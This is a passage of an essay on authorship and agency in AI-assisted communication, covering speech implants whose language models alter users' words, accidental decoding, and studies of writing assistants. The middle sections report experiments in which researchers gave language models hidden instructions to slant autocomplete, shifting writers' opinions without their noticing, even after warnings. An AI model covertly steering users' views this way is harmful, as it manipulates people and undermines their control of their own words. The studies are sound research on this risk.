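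Willett and colleagues also measured errors before the language model was applied. The brain decoder got about 20 percent of the phonemes wrong with the large vocabulary and about 21 percent with the 50-word one. It was no better in the 50-word test, so the lower word error rate came from having fewer words to choose from.

If a word has four phonemes and errors occur independently, a phoneme error rate of 19.7 percent would leave only 42 percent of words intact. The system got about 76 percent right. Real errors cluster, so the calculation is crude, but it suggests that the language model repaired a large share of the words. Willett and colleagues stress that the phoneme sequences were often sensible on their own and that good performance does not depend too heavily on the language model. Both can be true, since the system decoded four fifths of the sounds correctly from the woman's brain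 activity, but many words still needed repair.

The researchers then reprocessed the same recordings with a better language model, and the word error rate fell from 23.8 to 17.4 percent, while the phoneme error rate did not change. Because they changed only the AI, this is close to a pure test of how much the text depended on it. At least six words in every hundred depended on which language model the laboratory used. In this case, the better model brought the text closer to what the participant was trying to say. But a language model's prior can reduce a person's control over her words in one sentence and restore it in the next, and average error rates show only the net effect.

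By 2024, brain signals determined more of the output. *An accurate and rapidly calibrating speech neuroprosthesis* (Card, Wairagkar and colleagues, 2024) describes a man with ALS who had twice as many electrodes implanted in the relevant area. His word error rate was 0.44 percent on the first day, with a 50-word vocabulary. It was 9.8 percent on the second day, with a 125,000-word vocabulary, and settled at about 2.5 percent.

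Those figures come from tasks in which he copied sentences from a screen, so the researchers knew what he was trying to say. Free conversation provides no such record, so Card and colleagues worked out what he had meant by asking him, considering the context and inspecting the phoneme probabilities. They could confirm 925 of 1,189 sentences, and the word error rate in those was 3.7 percent. In one session they checked every sentence with him, and the error rate was 2.5 percent.

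### Two years at home

The same man, Casey, later used the system in daily life. In *Living life through a brain-computer interface* (2026), which he wrote with one of the researchers, he describes the first research session as "pure elation" but says speech alone was not enough, because he also needed to control a computer mouse to work. From the tenth month after surgery, he could use the implant without a researcher present. By the time of the 2026 study, he had used it for more than 3,800 hours, kept a full-time job and produced 183,060 sentences at an average of 56 words per minute. Before the implant, he managed 6.3 words per minute with a head-controlled mouse and 6.8 through people who had learned to understand his speech.

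In copying tasks, the newest decoder got 99.2 percent of words right. The user's own sentences were harder to decode. He rated 53.3 percent of them as completely correct when they first appeared, corrected another 12.9 percent, and accepted 26.1 percent as mostly correct, meaning at least two thirds of the words were right. The remaining 8 percent or so were wrong.

His sentences averaged about eleven words. If errors were independent, 99.2 percent accuracy per word would have made about 92 percent of such sentences perfect. Three things explain part of the gap. An older decoder produced most of the sentences. Casey had switched to mouthing words silently, which was faster and less tiring but less accurate. He also rated strictly, counting "cats" for "cat" as a mistake. Still, Card and colleagues acknowledge that his independent conversation was not consistently as accurate as his performance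 with prompts. Benchmarks that use prompted sentences probably overstate how accurately a speech implant decodes what its user chooses to say.

The errors are also hard for anyone else to spot, because a language model turns even a failed decoding into something like English. Casey rated "we were to understand or figure out in that moment" as incorrect. One of his mostly correct sentences was "he was also creating a video game for killer whales". A stranger could assume that either was what Casey meant to say, and the system can read them aloud in a synthetic copy of his voice from before he became ill.

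From about a year after surgery, the language model received Casey's recently decoded sentences as context, so the machine's past guesses influenced its next ones. This helps when the sentences are right, since people tend to stay on a topic, but a wrong sentence left in the context can make related errors more likely. Javdani and colleagues avoided the same problem with robotic arms by counting only the user's own commands as evidence of the goal.

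Another design works without a vocabulary. In *An instantaneous voice-synthesis neuroprosthesis* (2025), Maitreyee Wairagkar and colleagues decoded the sound of a voice directly from brain activity, with almost no delay. Because no language model restricts the output to allowed words, a user can produce invented words and interjections and can change his intonation. However, listeners misunderstood many of the words. They still have to guess at what they can't hear, based on their own expectations, but they know that they are guessing and can ask him to repeat himself, whereas a reader who sees a clean line of text has no reason to ask.

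### Words nobody meant to say

A speech implant can also start when the person isn't trying to speak, because the areas it records from are active at other times. Schippers, Vansteensel and colleagues (2025), in *Don't put words in my mouth*, studied five people who could speak normally and had electrodes on the surface of the brain for epilepsy treatment. The participants said the syllables "do, re, mi, fa, so, la, ti", aloud or silently, and on other trials watched and heard a woman say them. The researchers trained decoders only on speaking and resting, then tested them on the recordings of listening. Decoders that detected a person's own syllables very reliably could still classify listening as speaking.

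Such a device might produce an answer for its user while someone else is talking. If we judge control by who starts the speech, the user has then lost it entirely, even if she would have chosen the same words. Schippers and colleagues warn that caregivers may begin to disregard a device that does this often. The caregivers would then also miss the sentences she did mean.

They also found that a classifier could distinguish listening from speaking and resting with high accuracy, which suggests a remedy. Silva, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Implications of shared motor and perceptual activations on the sensorimotor cortex*, built such a system for two people who could not speak after strokes. They trained it on listening and reading as well as attempted speech, and added a second model to verify each detected attempt. The system never activated falsely in 63.2 minutes, while the participants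 listened to podcasts, read articles and tried to say words from a list of ten.

However, the test lasted only 63 minutes. If false activations come at a steady rate, seeing none in that time is still compatible, at the usual 95 percent confidence level, with a true rate of nearly three an hour. For someone who uses an implant ten hours a day, that would be up to 28 unintended utterances daily. The true rate may be far lower, but confirming that would take a longer test. The safeguard added little delay. The system waited 3 to 3.5 seconds after detecting speech, but it needed most of that time to identify the word, and the verification took only about a tenth of a second.

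Inner speech, the silent talking that people do to themselves, is a more sensitive case. Erin Kunz and colleagues reported in 2025 that electrodes in the motor cortex can pick up some of it, and they tested two safeguards. First, they trained the decoder to treat inner speech as silence while still decoding attempted speech. This prevents leaks, but it also rules out communicating by inner speech, which some people want to do because attempting to speak tires them. For those people, they tested a system that decodes nothing until the user thinks of an unusual phrase, which serves as a password. This lets the user decide when decoding begins, but after that she has to keep track of whether it is still on.

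Sankaran and Chiong (2026), in *Speech Restoration & Mental Surveillance as Conflicting Ethical Concerns in Neural Speech‐Decoding Research*, argue that these cases depend on communicative intent, meaning whether the person wants to communicate what the decoded activity represents. They compare two kinds of signal. Activity in the motor cortex controls the tongue, lips and jaw, and is usually strong only when a person deliberately tries to speak. Activity in the brain's network for meanings is similar whether someone is about to speak, watching a film or thinking privately. A decoder that reads meanings can therefore capture the gist of a thought the person never meant to share.

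Sankaran and Chiong want researchers to test whether a decoder trained on deliberate communication produces no output when the person isn't trying to communicate. They do not conclude that researchers should keep to the motor cortex. Some strokes and some forms of ALS damage it, and those patients may need a decoder that reads meanings. The findings on inner speech also show that a motor signal does not guarantee intent.

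Communicative intent is the right standard for whether a device should speak, but it doesn't determine which words the device should say. The man who asked for Dov intended to communicate, but got Dave. Sankaran and Chiong acknowledge that their notion is still unclear here, since a person can intend a meaning but choose the wrong word, or intend a word but get a sound wrong. They also want prospective users to help decide how much automatic completion a speech implant should use. A device could speak only when its user intends to communicate and still supply most of the message itself.

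### From correcting a word to drafting a reply

Language models can help a person who cannot speak to very different degrees:

| What the machine does | What the person supplies | What the machine supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Corrects a word | An attempt at every sound | A choice between similar-sounding words |
| Completes a sentence | The opening words, and acceptance of the rest | The ending, from what usually follows |
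| Drafts a reply | Notes, an instruction or only a tap | The wording, and perhaps the point |

A system that corrects a word has evidence from the brain, however noisy, about that word, but a program that completes a sentence has no such evidence about the ending. If a woman types "I can't come because" and accepts the suggestion "I'm tired", her real reason may be that she dislikes the host, and nothing she did before accepting showed what her reason was. When a program drafts the whole message, even the main point may come from the program.

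Bradford Smith, who has ALS and cannot speak, has an implant from Elon Musk's company Neuralink that lets him move a cursor by thought. *MIT Technology Review* reported in May 2025 that he had used Grok, the chatbot made by another of Musk's companies, to draft answers to questions from the public. Smith said that he was responsible for the content and had used AI for the drafting.

The implant carried Smith's selections to the computer, where Grok composed text without access to his brain activity. Unlike Casey's printed sentences, Grok's wording didn't have to fit any attempt by Smith to say those words. How far an answer was his depends on what he gave Grok. If he supplied the facts and opinions and Grok turned them into paragraphs, a change in his views would have changed the answer. If he passed on a question and approved the reply, his views could change the answer only if he rejected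 or edited it.

His statement about responsibility doesn't settle the matter, and perhaps he didn't mean it to. A minister is responsible for a speech that an aide wrote, but the audience learns little from that about where the ideas came from.

On one view, all this is an editor's help. The people who interpreted Casey's slurred speech also guessed, relying on context and on knowing him, and nobody accused them of writing his sentences. People who can speak already accept spelling correction and hire speechwriters, so it would be unfair to hold disabled people to a stricter standard of authorship. This view fits Casey's ordinary sentences well, because he attempted each word, saw the result and could change it.

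The case for joint authorship begins when the machine contributes something its user would not otherwise have said, just as an editor who adds a new argument to an article has done more than edit. If Grok added a reason or a joke to one of Smith's answers and he kept it because he liked it, crediting only one of them would be incomplete, because part of the answer came from Grok and Smith chose to publish it. Whether approving such an idea on reflection can make it fully one's own is a further philosophical question, and whether suggestions change what people believe is an empirical one.

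The harshest description, that the machine puts words in the person's mouth, is literally true in some cases. It applies to a decoder that speaks while its user is listening, and to "Dave" when the care partner calls the wrong man before anyone notices. It would also apply to a draft that a tired user approves without reading. No single label covers everything a language model does for one person. Casey could have received an editor's help in one sentence and words he never meant in the next, both from the same system. Authorship is therefore best judged message by message, based on what the person supplied, what the machine added, and whether the person had a real chance to change it.

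### What the safeguards cost

Asking the user to confirm each sentence is the least burdensome safeguard. Casey selects a button by looking at it for half a second to a second, and an average sentence takes him about twelve seconds to say, so confirming slows him by less than a tenth, not counting the time he spends reading. It protects him less in face-to-face conversation, because words appear on the screen as he speaks and a person beside him can read a wrong sentence before he rejects it. Casey told the researchers that he turns the rating step off three or four times a week, because his chair is too far from the eye tracker or because he needs to talk very quickly in an emergency. He estimated that this affects under 1 percent of his sentences, but a wrong word may matter most in an emergency.

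Correction costs far more. Peracha, Iacobacci and colleagues (2026), in *A Personalized and Adaptable User Interface for a Speech and Cursor Brain-Computer Interface*, timed Casey's successful corrections. Choosing a different version of the whole sentence took him 18 seconds on average, and replacing individual words took 46. Added to the time needed to say the sentence, this cuts his speed a good deal:

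| | Average length | Time to say it at 56 words per minute | Time to correct it | Resulting speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 11 words | 12 s | none | 56 words per minute |
| Choosing another sentence | 9 words | 10 s | 18 s | about 20 words per minute |
| Replacing words | 18 words | 19 s | 46 s | about 17 words per minute |

Even the slowest of these is well over twice as fast as his head mouse. But a conversation can move on during a 46-second pause, which helps explain why he accepted a quarter of his sentences as mostly correct. Peracha and colleagues point out that a listener often needs only the gist, but he may want every word to be right in a written report.

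Casey also relies partly on language models when he corrects a sentence. The alternative sentences come from the same models that made the mistake, and another language model suggests replacement words. Like Anna with her four replies, he first chooses from options that a machine has generated. He can also type a replacement on the on-screen keyboard, which is slow but lets him enter any word he likes. With the final version of the correction screen, he got 59 percent of the sentences he tried to correct completely right. The figure was 76 percent when he typed a replacement on the keyboard.

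Marking shows other people which words to treat with caution. Casey's ratings already do some of this, since people around him can see whether he has called a sentence correct. A system could do more without taking any of his time, because it assigns a probability to each sentence it considers. It could underline "Dave" whenever "Dov" was a close second, so the care partner would know to ask. Drafted messages could be labeled to show that the sender supplied the points and an AI the wording. The likely drawback is that if every message from a disabled person carries a warning, readers may take all of them less seriously, even those the machine didn't change.

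Training the language model on the person's own writing changes the prior itself. If the man's messages mention Dov often, the odds in favour of Dave might fall from 10 to 1 to 2 to 1. The same brain signal would then produce "Dov", which would now have a probability of 60 percent. This takes no extra time while he is speaking and may save some, because he has fewer errors to correct. It should help most with the names, dialect and swearing that a general model handles badly.

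A personal model can still produce the wrong words for a user who changes his mind, as happened to the man whose "no" came out as "yes" because of his past answers. The more the model's drafts sound like the user, the harder it is for his friends to notice that an idea came from the machine, and the easier he may find it to approve a draft without checking it carefully.

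## Do writing suggestions change what people write and think?

Autocomplete gives a cleaner test of control than a speech implant does. An implant can print "Dave" when its user tried to say "Dov", but an email program that shows the rest of a sentence in grey cannot put a single word into the message by itself. The writer presses a key to accept the grey text, or keeps typing and it disappears. If the assistant still influences the message, it must do so through what the writer reads and chooses. (Implant users can refuse a suggested reply too, but typing their own costs them much more.)

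Researchers can also run half of the test of dependence almost literally, by swapping the AI. They randomly assign hundreds of people to assistants with different leanings. The groups have similar opinions on average before writing, so a consistent difference afterwards comes from the assistant.

### An assistant with an opinion

*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) first showed that an opinionated writing assistant can affect the writer's own opinion as well as the text. The researchers asked 1,506 Americans to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society, as a reply in a simulated Reddit discussion. A third of them wrote unaided. The others saw suggestions from the language model GPT-3 when they paused for about a second and a half. GPT-3 had hidden instructions to argue either that social media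 is good or that it is bad, depending on the group.

When a writer argued strongly for the opposite view, the model followed the writer instead of its hidden instruction, so the researchers inserted a second instruction just before the writer's latest sentence. After that, 86 percent of the complete sentences the model suggested took the intended side.

Independent judges then rated every sentence in the posts. People who wrote unaided argued that social media is bad in 38 percent of their sentences and good in 28 percent. Writers with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as the unaided group to argue that it is good, and writers with the critical assistant were twice as likely to argue that it is bad. Yet the two assisted groups wrote 63 percent of their sentences without help and took only 11.5 percent entirely from the model.

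Some of this effect came from convenience, since paid participants want to finish quickly. The effect was largest in posts written in less than 160 seconds, but it was still about half as large when people spent four to six minutes.

In a survey after the task, 45 percent of those who had used the favourable assistant said social media is good for society, compared with 35 percent of those who had written unaided. Opinions shifted by 0.22 standard deviations with the favourable assistant and 0.19 with the critical one. The larger shift would move a person from the middle of the unaided group to about the 59th percentile, which is small but not negligible for a few minutes of writing.

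Jakesch and colleagues waited until afterwards to ask participants what they had thought before the discussion, because they feared that stating a view beforehand would commit people to it. They found that the assistant had affected this answer as well. If people remember their old opinion as closer to the AI's than it was, they will have trouble noticing the change.

Few people noticed that the assistant's suggestions were unbalanced. Only 10 percent of those who already agreed with it thought so, as did 30 percent of those who disagreed. Only about 20 percent of those who disagreed believed that it had influenced their argument.

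### Five more topics

Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues, several of them from the same team, published two further experiments in *Science Advances* in March 2026. The experiments had 2,582 participants in total, and both were preregistered, meaning the researchers committed to a plan before collecting data.

Dolan (2026), in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, describes the first experiment, in which 1,485 people wrote a short essay on standardized testing in schools. One group wrote unaided. Another received autocomplete suggestions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5, which the researchers had instructed to favour testing. A third read a list of the AI's arguments for testing, then wrote without autocomplete.

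On a scale from 1 to 5, where 3 meant "not sure", people who had used the assistant ended up on average almost half a point closer to its position than the unaided group. The list of arguments had a weaker effect.

The second experiment fixed the main weakness of the 2023 study by measuring opinions weeks before the writing task. Each of 1,097 people wrote about one of four topics, with suggestions from GPT-4. According to Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions*, the researchers gave the assistant a liberal slant on the death penalty and genetically modified organisms, and a conservative slant on fracking and voting rights for felons. Participants moved from their earlier opinions towards the assistant's position, while the control group did not. The effect appeared across topics and political leanings.

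Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that roughly three quarters of the people who received suggestions called them "reasonable and balanced". Most also denied that the assistant had influenced them. In the second experiment, neither warning some participants about the bias before the task nor telling others straight afterwards reduced the shift, although the researchers had expected that telling people would protect them.

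### People who accepted nothing

About 30 percent of the participants in the first experiment accepted no suggestions, and Dolan writes that the shift occurred even among them. If so, rejecting every suggestion does not protect a writer's opinions.

Williams-Ceci's own words in the same article are more cautious. She says that attitudes shifted "even including" these participants, and that mere exposure "may be enough". That could mean only that the average still shows a shift when the refusers are included. For example, the average shift would be 0.45 points if the 30 percent who refused did not move at all and the other 70 percent moved by about 0.64 points.

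The researchers were right to keep the refusers in the average, because they randomized who got an assistant but not who accepted its suggestions. A comparison of only the refusers with the unaided group would be hard to interpret, since people who refuse every suggestion probably disagree with the assistant more often or are more confident writers. Suggestions could plausibly change the opinions of people who reject them all, but these reports don't establish that they do.

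There is better evidence that suggestions can affect what people write without being accepted. Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026), in *Reactive Writers*, interviewed 19 people while replaying their writing sessions to them, and reanalysed 1,291 of the sessions from 2023. One man disliked the assistant's cheerful suggestion about social media and said it made him want to argue against it. Although he rejected the suggestion, it still determined what he wrote about.

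In the logs, the odds that a topic appeared in an essay were about 4 times as high when the writer had seen at least one suggestion on it. When Bhat and colleagues counted only words the writers had typed themselves, the odds were still 1.65 times as high. Part of this association may arise because autocomplete continues what the writer has begun, so someone who starts writing about addiction will see suggestions about addiction. Bhat and colleagues acknowledge that their work is not strictly causal. But people were randomly assigned to the two assistants, and those with the critical one wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness, while those with the favourable one wrote more about global connections.

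### How could a suggestion change someone's mind?

One possible explanation is that a suggestion draws the writer's attention to one argument just when he or she is looking for something to say. Several people whom Bhat and colleagues interviewed described this. One had stopped to compose her next thought when a sentence appeared, and found herself reading instead of thinking. Another said he would not have thought of misinformation and hate speech on his own. The logs fit these accounts. Writers accepted about 31 percent of their text from the AI but saved only about 7.5 percent of their time, apparently because they spent much of the rest judging suggestions.

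In Williams-Ceci's first experiment, reading a list of arguments changed people's minds less than writing with the assistant did, so new information is not the whole explanation. But participants saw the list once, before writing, whereas the assistant offered an argument at every pause. The comparison therefore doesn't rule out that people changed their minds mostly because they were paying attention to the arguments while they wrote.

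Another possible explanation is self-persuasion. Psychologists have long known that writing in favour of a view can move the writer towards it. People may change their opinion to ease the discomfort of writing something they don't believe, or they may infer what they think from what they wrote. The weak effect of the list fits this explanation, as does Jakesch and colleagues' finding that the assistant strongly influenced people who often accepted its suggestions. The second finding is weaker evidence than it looks, because people who already agreed with the assistant accepted more of its suggestions. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the experiments were not designed to isolate a mechanism. An experiment that showed people the same suggestions at the same moments, but with no key for accepting them, could help test this explanation.

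People may also treat a suggestion as a norm, or what a knowledgeable person would write. In the 2023 study, 84 percent of those who agreed with the assistant said it had expertise, and only 15 percent of those who disagreed with it said it lacked expertise. One of Bhat's interviewees called the suggestions "more like a default". However, participants in the 2023 study did not indicate in their comments that they felt obliged to comply. The failed warnings also count against this explanation, since people who follow a source out of trust should follow it less after learning that it is slanted.

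The interviews suggest that people felt in control throughout because they knew they could reject or rewrite anything. One of them argued that the AI hadn't influenced him because he had chosen not to use some of its suggestions. But rejecting individual sentences does not protect a writer from the influence of a skewed selection. Anna had the same problem with her four replies, although she could not see a fifth option, whereas these writers could have typed their own at any time.

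### Assistants that nobody set out to bias

An assistant without hidden instructions still suggests whatever its training has made most likely. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2025), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, asked 60 people in India and 58 in the United States to write four short texts, such as one on their favourite food. Some wrote alone, and others had autocomplete from GPT-4o, which was given no instructions about culture. Its most common suggestions were pizza and sushi for favourite food, and Christmas for favourite festival.

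The suggestions supplied 53 percent of the characters in the Indian participants' essays and 42 percent in the Americans'. Both groups finished about a third faster. Agarwal and colleagues report that the Indian writers' texts moved towards Western styles and lost cultural detail. They also report that Indians had to modify suggestions in 63.5 percent of their tasks, compared with 59.4 percent for Americans. Each figure has a standard error of more than 4 points, so the difference may be due to chance.

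The model did adapt its suggestions when a writer supplied Indian context first. Like GPT-3 in the 2023 study, it adapted to people who had already committed themselves and influenced those who had not.

Many people now let the AI draft the whole text and then edit it. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, studied this with ordinary versions of Claude, DeepSeek and ChatGPT. In their main study, 1,501 British adults were given political statements. For each one, they rated their agreement, listed their reasons and wrote a paragraph. An AI then wrote a paragraph from the rating, the reasons or the finished paragraph, and the writers had to edit it until it reflected their opinion.

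They changed the AI's paragraph only 23 percent of the time, and most changes were minor. They preferred it to their own paragraph in 63 percent of cases. Saving effort can't explain this preference, since they had already written their own. About half of those who preferred the AI's version said it reflected their opinion better.

About 10,000 other people then read the paragraphs without knowing which ones involved AI. When writers used AI, they seemed more confident (by 7.8 points out of 100), more informative (23.4) and more extreme in their politics (4.5). They also seemed less angry, better educated and richer. Readers' impressions of different writers became more alike on 22 of 29 measures. All three models had similar effects. A smaller effect remained even when the model only improved or rewrote the writer's full paragraph.

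AI can change a reader's impression of a writer by changing the opinion expressed or by expressing the same opinion better than the writer had. The second explanation is natural for the increase in clarity, which writers welcomed. But most writers did not want to seem more extreme, and they still approved paragraphs that had this effect. Röttger and colleagues measured how readers saw the writers, not whether the writers' own opinions changed, so their study does not extend Williams-Ceci's result to ordinary assistants. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) examines a related question, how far ordinary models shift the stance of posts that they improve or draft.

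*Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) reports an experiment in which people who saw an AI's answer to an analysis question wrote texts closer to it in vocabulary, structure and sentiment. Their texts also tended to be closer in meaning, but this difference was not statistically significant. The effect was strongest when the AI gave a complete answer instead of an outline.

### How far do the results carry?

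In the experiments that changed opinions, the researchers deliberately gave the assistants a strong bias. Nobody has shown that the milder leanings of a commercial product measurably change its users' opinions. A commercial assistant might have less effect because its bias is weaker, or more because people use it every day. Each participant wrote one short text, and the researchers measured opinions right afterwards, so the shift may have faded within a day.

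Both sets of experiments also lacked a comparison with suggestions from a human. A colleague who proposes sentences while someone writes might change that person's mind just as much. Even the list of arguments in Williams-Ceci's study came from the AI. Jakesch and colleagues guessed that the shift they caused was temporary and no larger than the effect of advertising, but they did not test either guess.

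Naaman, senior author on both opinion studies, worries more about scale. Millions of people may use the same model, and he told Science News that 20,000 people in Pennsylvania could flip an election. That is a fair reason to study small effects, although a half-point shift on a survey scale falls well short of a changed vote. Since the two studies share several authors, a replication by an unconnected group would be more useful than testing another topic.

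### What might protect a writer?

*Biased AI Autocomplete Shifts People's Opinions, and Warnings Do Not Help* (2026) reports that in Williams-Ceci's second experiment, opinions shifted by a similar amount with and without warnings. Röttger and colleagues told some writers that AI tends to make opinions seem more extreme, but these writers edited no more than before and liked the AI's paragraphs just as much.

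Warnings have reduced AI's influence in other settings. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, 2,144 Americans discussed economic policy with ChatGPT, which had instructions to change their minds. It was less persuasive to those who had first read that its training data leaned towards the opposing party. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* likewise reports that warnings reduced the bias people picked up from an AI that advised them on decisions. Warnings may work better in chats than in essays because users can more easily discount an argument that comes from the AI than one that may already be part of their own sentence. But the warnings also differed in content, and no one has tried the same warning in both settings.

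Williams-Ceci wonders whether a warning has to appear beside the suggestion. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* presents something close to this, a display that shows writers how similar their text is to the AI's while they type. People who tried it used it to decide when to rephrase, but the study did not test whether it protected their opinions. Bhat and colleagues would instead show inline suggestions only when the writer's direction is already clear, and move new ideas to a sidebar.

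Naaman writes down his thoughts before he asks an AI for help, so that he knows the original idea is his. This should limit the influence of autocomplete, whose suggestions tend to match a position the writer has already taken. It may help less when the AI provides a finished draft. The writers in Röttger's study all wrote down their own opinions first, and most of the time they still chose the AI's version.

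## Can people tell which actions and choices are their own?

Most people who wrote with a slanted assistant denied that it had influenced them. Users of robotic arms and implants also report how much control they feel, and designers often treat these reports as a measure of success. Whether designers should rely on them depends on where the sense of agency comes from. Psychologists have two main accounts of this, and under both, people can be wrong about what they did.

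### Prediction and inference

According to the comparator model, the sense of agency comes from the system that controls movement. When a woman reaches for a cup, her brain sends a command to her arm and uses a copy of it to predict what she will see and feel. It then compares the prediction with what she actually sees and feels. If the two match, the movement feels like hers. If somebody jogs her elbow, the two differ, and she notices at once that something else moved her.

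In *Apparent Mental Causation* (1999), Wegner and Wheatley proposed that people infer their agency, much as they infer that one billiard ball has moved another. A person feels that she willed an action if she thought of it just beforehand, the thought fits what happened, and she sees no other likely cause. For example, if a tree branch moved on a windless day each time she thought of it moving, she would soon feel that she was moving it. Wegner and Wheatley argue that people are in the same position with their own limbs. The feeling of will may often be accurate, but it rests on circumstantial evidence.

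The accounts differ on how much the motor system matters. According to *The Senses of Agency and Ownership*, a 2018 review, the inference account rejects any strong role for it. *Agency, authorship, and illusion* (2005), by the philosopher Eddy Nahmias, discusses a case from the neurologist Oliver Sacks that suggests this goes too far. The patient, Christina, lost the sense of where her limbs were and learned to move by watching herself. Her intentions came before her movements and matched them, and no other cause was apparent, yet she did not feel her normal agency and described herself as disembodied. However, comparing predicted and actual movement does little to explain how people tell who thought of a sentence. *Working Memory as a Candidate Mechanism*, a 2026 review, argues for models that combine low-level prediction errors with higher-level interpretation.

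Combined models fit well with a distinction between feeling and judgement. Didion, Garaialde and Coyle (2026) explain in *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act* that the feeling of agency runs in the background while a person acts, and she may notice it only when something goes wrong. The judgement comes afterwards, when she considers who caused the result. Anna, who tapped a ready-made refusal on her phone, would feel without reflection that she had pressed the button, but she would have to think about whether she wrote the message.

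### Claiming and disowning actions

Wegner and Wheatley tested the inference account with a computer mouse that two people moved together. Each of 51 students sat opposite a partner who was secretly working for the researchers. Both rested their fingertips on a small board mounted on the mouse and moved a cursor in slow circles over a picture of about 50 toys. About every 30 seconds, music in the student's headphones signalled when to stop. The student then marked a point on a line from "I allowed the stop to happen" to "I intended to make the stop", which the researchers scored from 0 to 100.

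The student also heard words, supposedly as a distraction. On four trials the partner, following instructions over the headphones, forced the cursor to stop on a particular toy, such as a swan. The student heard "swan" 30 seconds before the stop, 5 seconds before, 1 second before or 1 second after. Students rated the stop as more intentional when the word came 5 seconds or 1 second before it than at the other two times. Hearing a word did not draw students to the toy when they were free to stop anywhere, so the students probably did not help make the forced stops.

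The effect is smaller than its fame suggests. Nahmias points out that average ratings rose only from about 45 to about 60, so even the higher ratings didn't show much confidence among the students that they had made the stop. They also had good reason to be unsure, since they had agreed to stop at about that moment and had their fingers on the same board as their partner. They did intend to stop, although the partner decided where. Some ratings were also missing because the partner could not always force the stop. Each time point had between 27 and 40 usable ratings, and only eight students had usable ratings for all four time points.

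Another comparison in the same data is more troubling for anyone who relies on ratings. The students rated their intention at 56 on average when they were free to stop where they liked and 52 when the stop was forced, so their ratings barely distinguished their own stops from the forced ones.

A later experiment by Wegner and colleagues was less ambiguous. People looked in a mirror and saw another person's arms in place of their own, while a voice announced each gesture just before the arms made it. Nahmias reports that the announcements raised people's sense of control by about one point on a seven-point scale, but the average stayed below 3. People who could tell the arms weren't theirs did not come to believe they were moving them.

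People can also mistake their own actions for someone else's, and these mistakes can be larger. Wegner and Wheatley describe experiments by Wegner and Fuller in which students placed their fingers under a partner's on "yes" and "no" keys. The students were asked to sense the partner's tiny muscle movements and answer on the partner's behalf. The questions were easy, such as whether Washington is the capital of the United States. The partner heard none of them, so any knowledge in the answers came from the students. The students answered correctly 87 percent of the time, yet gave the partner 37 percent of the credit. The researchers were imitating facilitated communication, in which a helper steadies a disabled person's hand at a keyboard. Helpers sincerely believed that the words came from the disabled person, but the helpers were producing them.

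Electrical stimulation of the brain has separated movement from the belief that one has moved more sharply. In 2009, Michel Desmurget and colleagues described patients who were awake during brain surgery. Stimulating part of the parietal cortex, towards the back of the brain, made them want to move a hand, a foot or their lips. With a stronger current, they believed they had moved, although the researchers detected no muscle activity. Stimulating the premotor cortex, further forward, made their mouths and limbs move, but they denied having moved. Brief stimulation during surgery is very different from everyday life, but a brain-computer interface (BCI) also reads or stimulates the brain directly, so its designers can't assume that movement and the sense of having moved occur together.

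There is weaker evidence that outside interference can bias a choice without the person noticing. Wegner and Wheatley cite a 1992 study in which magnetic pulses to one side of the brain made people more likely to move the finger on the opposite side of the body, especially when they responded quickly. The participants still felt they were choosing freely, though Wegner and Wheatley caution that the study gave few details on how it assessed this.

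### Defending a choice one did not make

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) studied choices instead of movements in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it.

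Participants noticed the switch at the time in 46 of 354 trials, or 13 percent. Even those who had unlimited time and saw two fairly different faces noticed no more than 27 percent of the switches. The overall figure was at most 26 percent, including cases that people mentioned only in an interview afterwards. Johansson and colleagues called the effect choice blindness.

Most participants readily gave reasons for the choice they had not made. Some mentioned a feature that only the face in their hand had, such as dark hair when they had picked a blonde. Others gave reasons that fitted only their original choice. One, for example, said the woman was smiling while holding a picture of a solemn woman. Independent raters found the explanations on switched trials just as confident, detailed and emotional as those on normal trials. A fluent, specific explanation is therefore poor evidence that someone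 made the choice they are explaining. Researchers later extended the method to other decisions, including investments. *Choice blindness in financial decision making* reports that many participants still missed the switch when researchers accounted for attention and social effects.

Recent work casts doubt on whether participants are really "blind" to the switches, though. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, measured participants' pupils, which widen with surprise or mental effort, and found that they widened on switched trials even when participants reported nothing. Grassi and colleagues think that participants detected the change at some level and hesitated to say so. Three experiments by Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues (2025), in *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness*, provide some support for this, as participants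 reported more switches when the experimenter seemed unreliable. A wide pupil does not prove that someone consciously knew about the switch, and not every study has found an effect of social pressure. But politeness, or trust in an experimenter who seems competent, probably explains some of the failures to report a switch.

If a person does not notice that an AI system's output differs from what she chose, her approval does not show that she got what she wanted. The same is true if she half notices but assumes that the system knows better. The second problem is easier to fix, because a designer can make objecting quick and private and can tell users that the system makes mistakes.

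### Measuring the feeling without asking

Because people's answers are easily swayed, many psychologists prefer a measure that does not ask about control. In 2002, Patrick Haggard and colleagues found that when people press a key and cause a sound, they judge the two events to be closer together in time than they are. Haggard called this effect intentional binding. When the movement was involuntary, people judged the interval to be longer than it was. Researchers measure binding by asking people where a fast clock hand was at the moment of each event, or by asking them to estimate the interval. If someone judges a real gap of 400 milliseconds to be 350, the binding is 50 milliseconds.

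The main objection is that binding may reflect a belief about causes. Marc Buehner reported in 2012 that people who only watched a machine press the button also underestimated the interval, as long as they believed the press caused what followed. The effect was stronger when they pressed the button themselves, so acting may contribute to binding. But if watching a machine can also produce binding, its presence does not show that a person felt in control.

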